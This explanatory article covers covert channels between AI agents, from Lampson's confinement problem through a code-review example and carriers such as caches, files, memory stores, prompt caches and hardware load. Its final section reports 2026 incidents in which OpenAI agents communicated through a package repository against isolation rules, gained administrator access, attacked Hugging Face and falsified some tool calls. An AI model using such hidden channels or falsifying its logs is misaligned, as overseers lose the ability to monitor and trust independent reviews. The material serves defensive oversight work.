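# Covert channels between AI agents outside message text

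## What is a covert channel, and when do two AI agents have one?

A covert channel is a path by which one party can inform another through something that was not intended for communication between them. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term for programs that share a computer, and security researchers have studied such channels ever since. They are now also a concern for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by acting on a computer. Agents that run on the same machines share storage, software services and processors. An overseer who reads everything the agents write to each other can therefore miss information that they pass through these shared resources.

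### The confinement problem

In Lampson's setting, a customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns, and wants the work done without any of the data reaching that owner. Even if ordinary protection works, so that the service can read only what the customer has granted it, the service may still do its job badly or leak the data. Bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can use as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

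Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude. The service can save the data in a file in its owner's directory, or send a message to a process the owner controls. Others are much harder to stop. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill only reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can observe the effect on performance. Lampson granted that this path is noisy and possibly very slow, but a suitable code will get the information through as long as there is any effect on performance.

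He sorted these paths into three kinds:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outside program can read, at once or later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information, and the service loads extra information onto them.
- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the effect on system load.

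Lampson rejected total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that the customer determine everything the service feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer would compute the price from published specifications, and the service could refuse the job. For system load, the operating system would hold the program to a specified pattern, slowing it down if necessary. Because this may take a lot of resources, he offered a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. He also doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

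### From programs to agents

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, for example to run a command, open a web page or change a file. The software returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Developers commonly run an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach or change. When several agents work together, an overseer may add a message monitor, a person or program that reads only the text the agents send each other over permitted channels.

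For example, a company might have two agents, A and B, review the same change to its payment software. Each works in its own sandbox and should decide independently whether to approve or reject the change. The agents may write to each other about practical matters, such as a broken test machine, and a monitor checks every message. But they also share a package cache, which stores downloaded software libraries to make later installs faster, and a queue for test runs. Their sandboxes run on one physical host, so they share its processor and memory too. A's opinion of the code is the confidential data, and B is the party who should not receive it.

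Whether A and B have a covert channel depends on the company's rules as well as its machinery. The Orange Book, the United States Department of Defense's security standard of the 1980s, defined a covert channel as one that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains that the same flow can therefore be a covert channel under a policy that forbids two parties any exchange, and an authorised channel under a policy that allows it. If the company had told A and B to pool their findings, using the test queue to do so would be odd but would not break the rules. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) also treats a channel as a concern only where the two processes belong to separate protection domains and may not communicate directly. A and B may communicate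 directly, but not about their verdicts, so the cache, the queue and the host are a problem only for that subject.

### Storage channels and timing channels

The meaning of "covert channel" has changed since 1973. Kemmerer called a channel overt if it uses objects that people normally regard as containers for data, such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses things they don't, such as file locks, device-busy flags and the passing of time. He divided covert channels into storage and timing channels, and acknowledged in a footnote that his definition departs from Lampson's. Millen's 1999 paper *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reported that the field called both storage and timing channels covert, and had moved the legitimate channels to a separate subject, information hiding. As a result, the bill, probably the most memorable example in the paper that introduced covert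 channels, is not a covert channel under Kemmerer's definition or the later usage.

In a storage channel, the sender changes some stored state and the receiver later observes it. The glossary of NIST, the United States standards institute, still defines a *covert storage channel* this way, and adds that both the writing and the reading may be indirect. In a timing channel, the sender affects when things happen and the receiver measures the timing. In NIST's definition of a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its own use of a resource to change the response time that the other party observes.

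The reviewers' test queue can serve as either a storage channel or a timing channel. If B looks up how many jobs are waiting, it reads a stored number that A's submissions have changed. If B can't see that number but notices that its own tests took nine minutes instead of three, A's submissions have reached B through the delay.

Gligor held that storage and timing channels do not differ fundamentally in theory, and he kept the two terms only for consistency with the Orange Book. Every timing channel involves at least one stored variable, even if a short-lived one, and an analyst can turn either kind into the other by changing how the sender and receiver synchronize. Wray (1992) discussed channels that fit neither class clearly, and Millen joked about how hard the two are to tell apart. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives a workable test: a channel is a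 timing channel if the receiver must measure time to use it.

The test is worth keeping because an overseer can hope to list the stored state that A and B share, but would find it much harder to list the ways one agent can delay the other. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) pointed to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that none of the machine state it touches can serve as a storage channel. They judged that proving the same for timing channels, in a system of any size, was beyond the formal methods of the day, so analysts had to rely on measurement.

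### Side channels, hidden text and unwatched places

A covert channel has a willing sender, whereas in a side channel the receiver picks up information that the source leaks unintentionally during normal operation. Writers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) observes, partly because both channels can run through the same hardware. A willing sender transmits information through the mechanism at a higher rate than a victim leaks it, so *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats the capacity of the covert channel as the upper limit for the corresponding side channel. Closing the covert channel therefore also closes the side channel.

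For the two reviewers, side channels matter as much as covert ones. Suppose A suspects a fault in the encryption code and installs a library for testing encryption. B goes to install the same library, finds it already in the cache, and guesses that A has been examining the encryption code. A sent nothing and broke no rule, but B's review is no longer independent. Whatever A intended, the company has lost what it wanted from a second reviewer.

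Steganography hides a message inside content that looks innocent. Millen distinguished it from covert channels, which connect processes that have no permission to communicate. In information hiding, the parties may talk, but somebody censors what they say, so they hide the forbidden part inside the permitted part. His standard example is a picture that carries a secret in the least significant bits of each pixel. A and B could attempt something similar through the wording of their permitted messages. The message monitor might catch that signal by reading more closely, or block it by rewording the text. It could do neither with a signal in the test queue, because that signal doesn't appear in the messages.

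Recent work on AI security does not always distinguish steganography from covert channels outside the text. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists four kinds of covert channel that it cannot fully remove: the intervals between an agent's calls, the length of its outputs, the choice of whether to make a call, and the choice among several acceptable summaries or phrasings. Choosing among phrasings is steganography in Millen's sense, while the intervals and the presence of calls lie outside the text. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which concerns what agents send out of a system, also draws on research into both timing and payloads hidden in text, images and audio. A claim that a tool "detects covert channels between agents" may therefore cover only channels within the text.

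Agents can also leave plain messages in a place that nobody watches. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI that should have been isolated in separate sandboxes left each other readable messages in the cache of a shared package repository. Whether this counts as a covert channel depends on the definition. It would be covert under the Orange Book's definition, because it broke the rule of isolation, but a note in a file would be overt under Kemmerer's, because a file is a container for data. Once an overseer knows about the place, they can read the notes without decoding them, and extending the monitor to cover that place solves most of the problem. By contrast, an overseer who checks the waiting times in a test queue sees only numbers, which may mean nothing.

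### What a channel needs

Kemmerer set out minimum criteria for storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender and receiver must both have access to some attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked. The sender must be able to force that attribute to change, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They need a mechanism for starting the communication and keeping its events in the right order. For a timing channel, both parties also need a time reference, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to alter how long the receiver takes to detect a change.

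The last criterion usually gets too little attention. In Lampson's example of a leak through file locks, one file carried the data and two others were used to signal when each side was ready. The receiver must also know what a change means. Gligor assumes, in examples of channels through a shared processor, that the sender and receiver have agreed in advance on set times and on which behaviour stands for a 1. This shared understanding is the convention. It hardly needed discussion for classical programs, because one attacker could write both of them. If nobody has given two AI agents a code, they must get a convention some other way, or the receiver must infer a meaning without one, as B did with the encryption library.

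In the code review, the first three conditions hold almost by default:

| Shared resource | What A can change | What B can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | which packages it holds | whether a package is already there |
| Test queue | how many jobs are waiting | its place in the queue, or its own delay |
| Physical host | the load on processor and memory | how fast its own work runs |

Each row in this table is only a candidate channel. The cache may hide its contents from B, or the host may be so busy with other customers' work that B can't detect A's effect. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that agents have communicated through a shared host, as in the last row, when testers asked them to try. Kemmerer discarded every attribute that failed any of the first three criteria, then looked for a scenario that satisfied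 the fourth, a step he said requires imagination and insight into the system. A channel that meets all four criteria exists even if nobody has used it, so the company can establish that A and B *could* share a verdict without any evidence that they did.

### Why independent review depends on the absence of a channel

A second reviewer is useful because it may catch what the first one missed. Suppose each agent wrongly approves one dangerous change in ten. If their errors are independent, both approve a dangerous change only once in a hundred. If B always adopts A's verdict, the rate returns to one in ten and the second review adds no protection. If B adopts A's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, both approve 5.5 dangerous changes in a hundred, so even this partial leak removes half the benefit of the second review.

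Sharing can be useful. Two reviewers who discuss the code openly may find a fault that neither would have found alone, and the company knows to count their conclusion as one joint judgement. When the sharing is hidden, the company counts one judgement as two. Lampson's contrast between bad work and leakage applies here, because a careless review may come to light when the software fails, but the record does not show whether two approvals were independent.

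Most of the classical literature is about secrets getting out. The reviewers' problem is closer to what security engineers call integrity, which concerns improper influence getting in. Gligor argued that covert channels matter for both, and gave the example of a program that prints a firm's cheques. If the program contains hostile code, an untrusted user can signal to it through a covert channel and so control which cheques it prints. No secret leaks, but the firm can no longer be sure that only authorised input determines its payments. In the same way, the company can no longer be sure that only the code determines B's verdict.

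Closing the channels between two reviewers is necessary to make them independent, but not sufficient. If A and B are copies of the same model, they may both overlook a fault because they learned the same habits, even if no information passes between them. Those habits are a common cause of both errors, and removing the shared cache would not change them.

The company also can't rely much on Lampson's easier option of limiting the channel's capacity. That works for a customer protecting a large file, since a slow enough channel will leak only a small part of it. But a verdict to approve or reject is one bit, so even a very slow channel can leak all of it. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally that agents able to choose which fact to send can do serious harm through a channel of negligible capacity.

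## What can carry information between agents besides message text?

The two code reviewers share more than the package cache, the test queue and the physical host. Anything that A can change and B can observe can carry information, and such carriers exist at every level, from the order in which an agent does its work to the processor that runs its programs. For an overseer, they differ mainly in where they leave evidence.

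An overseer may have four kinds of record. The message log holds the text agents send each other. A tool-call log holds each request an agent makes, usually with its result and the time. A file audit lists which program read or wrote which file. Host measurements track how much processor time, memory, disk and network traffic each sandbox uses. A company may keep only the message and tool-call logs, and if it rents its machines, the cloud provider may hold the host measurements.

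| Carrier | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Must both be active at once? | Noise | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, order, number and size of tool calls | The agent making the calls | Anyone who sees the calls or their effects | No, if a service keeps a history | Low for a clear choice, higher for number and order | Tool-call log |
| Time between actions | The agent, by waiting or by choosing slower work | Anyone who sees the actions arrive or can read their times | No, if something stores the times | High, unless the gaps are long | Message log or tool-call log, if it has exact times |
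| Files, file names, version history, memory stores | Any agent with write access | Any agent with read access | No | Very low | File audit, and often the tool-call log |
| Caches, queues, locks, counters, rate limits | Any user of the service | Any other user of the service | No for caches and counters, roughly yes for the others | Depends on how many others use the service | Tool-call logs of both agents, read together |
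| Load on processor, disk and network | Any program on the host | Any program on the host that can measure its own speed | Yes | High on a busy host | Host measurements, if frequent enough |
| Server that runs the models | Any client of the same server | Clients, through response times or usage figures | Yes for batches, no for caches | Moderate for long prompts, high for short ones | Usage records for caches, often none for batches |

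The noise column gives rough judgements about ordinary systems, except in the last row, where researchers have measured the noise of prompt caches. The message log appears only once, and only its timestamps are useful there.

### Tool calls and the time between them

Suppose A runs the payment tests four times before looking at anything else. Anyone who sees those calls can guess that A suspects the payment code, whether or not A meant to tell them. A could also use its calls to signal deliberately. It can run four test suites in 24 different orders, and each order could stand for something different, while the company allows every call and all the tests get done.

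Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found that a website can infer which part of a task an agent is working on from the agent's requests, and that the choice of page is a more reliable clue than the number, order or timing of requests. B doesn't receive A's requests as a website does, so A's calls inform B only if something makes them visible. For example, the test service might list recent runs by name. Some software for running several agents also shows each agent what the others have done, so B can read A's calls as easily as A's messages. An overseer assessing this carrier should therefore first find out where each agent can see the other's calls.

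A missing call can also carry information. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* acknowledges that a monitor of outgoing messages can't prevent an agent from leaking one bit by choosing whether to send a message. If A always runs a final check before it approves a change and never before it rejects one, B can infer a rejection when the check is missing from the list of recent runs. An overseer reading A's tool-call log will notice the missing call only if they know what A normally does.

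Timing works differently for an AI agent than for the programs in the classical literature. A language model takes in and produces text, and does nothing between steps. It can track elapsed time only if the text includes the time, perhaps from a timestamp added by the surrounding software or a command the agent runs to read the clock. The agent also can't control precisely when it acts, since a reply may take two seconds or forty depending on its length and the server load. Gaps between an agent's steps are therefore a poor way to carry information unless they are long.

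An agent with shell access can get around both limits by writing a small program that waits and measures far more precisely than the model can. So the programs the sandbox allows an agent to run matter more than the model's pace. Agents can also use stored times. If A saves a change at 14:05, a version-control system records that time and B can look it up the next day. Because B doesn't have to measure anything, this would count as a storage channel under the test that separates timing channels from the rest.

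### Files, version history and memory stores

Files are the most reliable carrier in the table. Agent A can write a sentence and agent B can read exactly that sentence a week later, as the agents at OpenAI did with the notes that METR described. B can also see whether a file exists, along with its name, size, time of last change and permissions. A content scanner finds nothing in an empty file, but B can still see the file's name in a directory listing.

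Version history can also carry information, because a version-control system keeps earlier states of each file, along with the author, time and a short note for every change. Deleting a file normally removes it only from the current version, so an overseer who checks only the current files could miss something that B can still retrieve. The reviewers are bound to share some of this history because they are reviewing the same change.

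A long-term memory store is a database where agents save notes for later sessions so that they don't have to relearn the same facts every time. If A and B use the same store, A might save a note that the retry logic in the payment module looks unsafe. When B starts its review, the software around B may search the store for relevant notes and put A's note into B's prompt, so that B reads A's opinion before forming its own.

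This case is awkward for the overseer because the software fetched the note without B asking for it, so B's tool-call log may contain no read. The evidence would be in the full prompt B received, or in the memory store's log if it keeps one. A store also connects sessions that are far apart in time. A company might start a fresh copy of the reviewer a month later and treat its opinion as new, even though it begins with notes from the first review.

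A file audit can show that A wrote something, but the overseer also needs to know whether B read it. Many systems record writes more fully than reads, because programs read files far more often than they change them. An audit that covers only writes can establish that the channel was open and that A used it, but not whether B read the file.

### Caches, queues, locks and limits

A service keeps some state only for its own operation, and users change that state by using the service. Examples include the package cache, the test queue, locks that mark a file or device as busy, and a counter that numbers each test run. If B's runs are numbered 412 and 415, B knows that somebody else started two runs in between. A rate limit caps how many requests a group of users can make in a given period. If A and B share an allowance of 100 requests a minute and B is refused after its sixtieth request, B knows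 that others have used the remaining 40.

These carriers last for different lengths of time. B can detect a lock only while A holds it, and a place in the queue only while the jobs are waiting. A rate limit carries information until the period resets. A package can stay in the cache for days, and a run number never changes. An overseer who keeps A and B from working at the same time would therefore block signals sent through locks and most of those sent through the queue, but the cache and the run number would still work.

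Most of the noise comes from other users. If twenty developers submit jobs to the test queue, B can't easily tell which delays come from A. If the company moves the two reviewers to a private system for safety, delays in their shared queue become a much clearer signal, because every job that isn't B's must be A's. The move reduces what outsiders can learn but may improve the channel between the two agents, unless the company also gives each of them a separate queue.

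The tool-call logs contain most of the evidence, although no single entry looks suspicious. In one log, A requests a test run, and in the other, B requests the length of the queue. An overseer could notice that B's decisions follow A's submissions only by comparing the two logs. The overseer must also know that the queue connects the two agents, and Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a systematic way to list such connections in advance.

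### Load on shared hardware

Lampson's example of system load applies almost unchanged to the reviewers, and it extends from the processor to memory, disk and network connections that the sandboxes share. Any program can create load, and another can look for the resulting slowdown if it can time its own work.

Both agents generally have to be active at the same time, because load disappears soon after the work stops. Free disk space is an exception. If both sandboxes share a disk, A can fill part of it and finish, and B can read the remaining space hours later without timing anything. An overseer should therefore treat disk speed and free disk space as separate carriers.

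A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine that gives each sandbox its own operating-system kernel. It would separate the reviewers' files and processes but would not give them separate processors, and agents in OpenAI's tests of October 2026 communicated at the processor level.

A's tool-call log would record the command that created the load, but probably not the load itself. Host measurements would show the pattern of load only if they were frequent enough. If a processor alternates between a second of full use and a second of rest, its average use over a minute is 50 per cent, the same as it could be under steady, moderate work. An overseer who had only that average could not detect the pattern.

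### The server that runs the models

An agent's commands usually run in its sandbox, but its model runs on an inference server, often at another company. The software around the agent sends that server a prompt at each step. Because an inference server typically handles requests from many clients, two agents in well-separated sandboxes may still share one.

When agents A and B use the same server, it may process their requests together in a batch, so a long request from A may delay one from B. The company running the agents can record how long each of its requests took, but only whoever runs the server knows which requests shared a batch.

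The second way is the prompt cache. Before a model replies, the server computes intermediate values for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so the server saves these values and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same tokens, which makes the response start sooner. The match must start at the first token, so changing one word at the top of a prompt prevents the server from reusing the values for anything after it.

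#### The audit of 2024

A fast response can therefore reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and early October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which would almost never match by accident. In the main tests, one user sent a prompt, then a second user sent one with the same first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times from this procedure with 250 from entirely new prompts.

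If the provider had no cache, both sets of times would come from the same distribution. The researchers measured the largest gap between the two distributions and reported a cache only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. To find out how widely each provider shared its cache, they tried the procedure first with a single user playing both parts, then with two users in the same organisation, and finally with users in different organisations.

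They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model, including OpenAI for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Caches for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation. This matches both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method worked.

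The audit also measured how noisy the carrier was. For most of the affected services, the researchers could detect caching after just one earlier request. Telling individual cached responses from uncached ones was harder. Average precision was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Accuracy fell to chance as the prompts or the matching part became very short, but was fairly stable for prompts over about 1,000 tokens.

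Gu and colleagues could not turn cache timing into a practical way of reading other people's prompts. Recovering a prompt piece by piece would require detecting a single additional cached token, which they couldn't do reliably. Measurements are also hard to repeat, because sending a prompt to check whether it is in the cache may put it there. The next fast response would then reveal only the tester's own earlier request. Checking whether a known text is cached is much easier than recovering an unknown one, and that could be enough for two reviewers to share a one-bit verdict.

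An overseer may learn very little about whether a service has a cache if such an audit finds no difference in response times. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache, so the researchers knew they had produced cache hits, yet they found no significant difference in its response times. The statistical test limits false alarms but gives no similar guarantee against missing a cache.

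#### What providers changed

The researchers told the affected providers about their results in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. To the researchers' knowledge, at least five providers made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed the search model before the paper appeared.

Providers' documentation now describes caches as separated by customer. OpenAI's developer guide rules out sharing caches across organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* also describes isolation by organisation, and Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* limits each cache of Anthropic's models to one customer project. These rules protect a company from other customers, but they don't separate A from B, since both agents probably work under the same company's account.

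OpenAI's guide says a developer can give each user or customer within one account a separate cache key. According to the guide, this helps prevent "cache-hit probing", in which somebody submits candidate prompts to find out whether matching content is already in the cache. The company in the example could give A and B separate keys. But the keys are optional, and the guide presents them mainly as a way to make each customer's bill easier to explain.

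The guide also shows that B may not need to time anything. OpenAI returns the number of cached tokens with each response, so the software around an agent can use that count to tell whether the cache held a match. The same cache is thus a timing channel for a client that measures delays and a storage channel for one that reads the count. The bill can carry information too, as in Lampson's paper, because cached tokens on OpenAI's recent models cost a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price, so what a customer pays depends on what earlier requests contained.

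A and B don't have to be active at the same time, because cached material lasts long enough for one reviewer to finish before the other starts. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, it lasts five minutes by default, restarting each time a request uses it, or an hour at extra cost. With OpenAI's recent models, it lasts at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays more.

The reviewers would have trouble using this cache through their normal prompts. Both begin with the same instructions, so B's first request may match the cache regardless of what A thinks of the code. To learn more, B would need to send a prompt that matched A's exactly from the beginning through A's later text, but the software around B normally assembles its prompts. OpenAI's recent models also cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. The risk is greater if the agents can call the model themselves, for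 example from a script that uses the company's account.

The usage figures also help the overseer. A company can collect the cached-token counts for each agent and look for matches it can't explain. Anthropic includes cache reads and writes in the usage figures for each session of its managed agents. The counts show how much text was reused but not which earlier request put it in the cache, so the company would need to keep the prompts to trace a match back to A.

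Companies that run models on their own servers must set these boundaries themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists a potential timing leak in the prompt cache of vLLM, an open-source inference engine. Gu and colleagues had suggested delaying cached responses to match the timing of uncached ones, which would hide the difference in speed while still saving processing. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that the cache can still leak information through the queue, because the time the server saves on one request also speeds up the requests waiting behind it.

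### Two published classifications

*AgenticOS* lists four channels that it can't eliminate, all involving an agent's calls to outside services. They are timing, size, presence (whether the agent makes a call at all) and content selection, which covers the order of items as well as the wording. The paper focuses on calls because agents in its design have no direct access to ordinary files, processes or network connections and must ask the system to act for them. It describes a conceptual architecture and reports no measurements of any of the four channels.

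Content selection is the hardest of these to see in a record. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), one model held a secret with four possible values and chose among four summaries of the same public report. A second model, told only whether each guess was right, learned to infer the secret from the choice. In the best pairing, it was correct 95 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Every summary was accurate and none mentioned the secret, so a reader who checked each message on its own would have found nothing wrong.

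*Whispering Agents* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead divides covert communication between agents into storage, timing and behavioural channels, the first two of which are the classical classes. Size, presence and content selection would fit most naturally under behaviour, but an agent's choice can also change stored state and so belong to both the behavioural and storage classes.

The storage class includes shared documents, which the AgenticOS list of four residual channels leaves out. Agents in that design can't open files freely, but the system can write an approved document for one agent and read it for another, so a document that both have permission to use can carry information between them. An overseer who treated the list as complete might never check documents or memory stores.

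AgenticOS's finer division is more useful for deciding what to log because presence, size and content selection need different records. A list of calls shows presence, but an overseer needs byte counts to see size and the actual output to see content selection. The "behavioural" category lumps all three together. Neither classification separates timing by level, although a ten-minute pause between two test runs would appear in a tool-call log, while a brief processor delay would at best appear in host measurements.

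The reference monitor for outgoing messages uses a different distinction. It separates data hidden in a message's content from signals in the timing, size, count, rate or order of messages, which it classes as side channels. This is useful to an overseer who already has a message monitor, because it shows which signals reading the text won't help detect. But the name can mislead, since "side channel" usually means an unintended leak and an agent may vary the timing of its messages deliberately.

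AgenticOS would also keep an audit log of every call, with fields including the caller, the permission it used, the system's decision, and a digest of the input and output. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Comparing digests can show that A sent different summaries on two occasions, but nobody can recover the wording from them. To investigate content selection, the overseer would also have to store the summaries and, if the system offered A a fixed set of options, the alternatives it could have chosen.

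## Have AI agents communicated through shared infrastructure without being told to?

AI agents communicated through shared infrastructure without being told to in at least two well-documented cases in 2026. In one, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated used an internal package repository as a message board. In the other, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left thousands of posts for each other on an old German wiki. Anyone who opened the right page could read most of the messages. The agents continued for weeks because the people responsible for them were looking elsewhere, or saw part of the activity and didn't act.

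### Notes in a package repository

The first case has two primary accounts, both from 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so each account is a partial check on the other, although OpenAI supplied the data for both.

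The repository was Artifactory, a commercial product that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that sandboxed agents could install packages without contacting the public internet. It did the same job as the code reviewers' package cache, but for far more agents, many of which shared a login.

OpenAI dates the first file an agent wrote to Artifactory to 20 April. The first message came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this and began adding their own. The shared login already allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

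Nobody had told the agents to do this, but OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In its past training runs, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents had improvised channels and training had then reinforced the behaviour. In one run it examined closely, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

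An agent also needs a reason to think that somebody will read its note. Agents using Artifactory had one, because it doesn't keep its users' activity separate. When an agent installed a package, the path it had fetched stayed in the cache, where other agents could see it. METR found that agents noticed each other this way before any of them had tried to communicate. One agent noted in its reasoning, which METR paraphrases, that other users' paths were in the cache and that this was important. OpenAI describes something similar from training. An agent would write a note to help itself remember something, or to test a service, and another agent that found the note would infer that it wasn't alone.

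The channel therefore began as a side channel. Agents unintentionally revealed their presence by installing packages, much as reviewer A revealed an interest in encryption by installing a testing library. The channel became covert when an agent wrote something for the others to find.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet with the help of information they found on the board, and in late June they were using it to share commands, results and login details. Their activity was so heavy that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator access. On 6 July, OpenAI started a fresh copy and told METR that doing so had erased every earlier message. It also withdrew the shared login from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

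### The board of 8 July

The agents had a new board within about a day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

METR traced the main board to a single agent, which had found that it could create directories in Artifactory's cache. It spent about seven hours on test entries and on its assigned task, which it eventually judged impossible. By then it had noticed that other agents were using the same repository, and its reasoning included the line "Could communicate via cache names!" It then created a directory with this name:

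`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The middle of the name identifies the task. The rest is a request for ideas, made because no other part of the target program used the faulty code's output.

OpenAI's report confirms that agents began using directory names as messages on 8 July, after previously writing plain text inside files. OpenAI's table of events puts the first directory message at 16:01 UTC, while METR puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The gap matches the seven hours that METR's agent spent on its experiments, so OpenAI's entry may record a test directory rather than a message. METR also found a less popular board on Artifactory that used a different method and was active about five hours before the main one.

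The clean-up of 6 July did not prevent this because OpenAI was responding to a break-in, and it closed the routes that the agents had used to gain administrator access. The agents could still create directories, which required only the permissions they need to install packages, so the channel survived. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. It also notes that the agents behind the new board ran on a research model that it had trained while the first board was in use. Erasing the cache removed the old messages, but not anything the model may have learned from that period.

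Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They asked questions, offered help, reported results and handed out work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score their work. METR judges that the group achieved some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

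Most of the messages were abbreviated English in capital letters. A directory name can hold only a short text, so agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, encoded the pieces, and made each one a separate entry. METR identified 5,855 files in just over a million entries and decoded 4,489 of them. Most of the decoded files were compressed archives in ordinary formats. The directory therefore contained tens of thousands of legible messages among a much larger number of entries that looked like random characters.

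The entries were readable, but the investigators sometimes had trouble interpreting them without a lot of surrounding context, while agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests that the agents already had much of this context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The agents in these tests were supposed to work independently, so a message monitor's log would have been empty whether or not the isolation had worked. OpenAI did receive other signs, and the table shows the number of days since the first note on 12 May.

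| Date | Days | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | 14 | An internal team saw an agent use the board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | 46 | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | 54 | An alert followed the outage. Responders found the break-in and rebuilt Artifactory |
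| 19–20 July | 68–69 | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts. Responders stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

Three of the four discoveries began with a problem elsewhere, such as a network scan or an unresponsive server. The final alert came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, three days after the company announced the break-in.

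The entry for 27 June is the most instructive. Responders had by then identified the channel and described it correctly, but a week later the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about it. Wider logging would not have fixed that. OpenAI's staff also needed a rule to treat any exchange of messages between agents that should be isolated as a serious finding, whatever the messages contain. The company now plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalating an incident. It also claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

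Investigators could find the agents easily once they knew where to look. For METR's last visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the board's location followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that the agents in its data produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. A search of the tool-call logs could have found the same agents on 8 July if anyone had known what to search for.

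Even a complete tool-call log may not be fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as it could tell, these were all small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders finally receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An overseer could check for falsified calls by comparing an agent's log with the repository's own record of the agent's actions, although agents with administrator access might be able to alter that record too.

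METR's evidence has gaps. OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, so METR did not examine the first weeks of the message board. OpenAI could also redact the published text, though METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Agents also passed information in places outside METR's main dataset, including other parts of Artifactory and external file services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found this plausible but did not check it closely.

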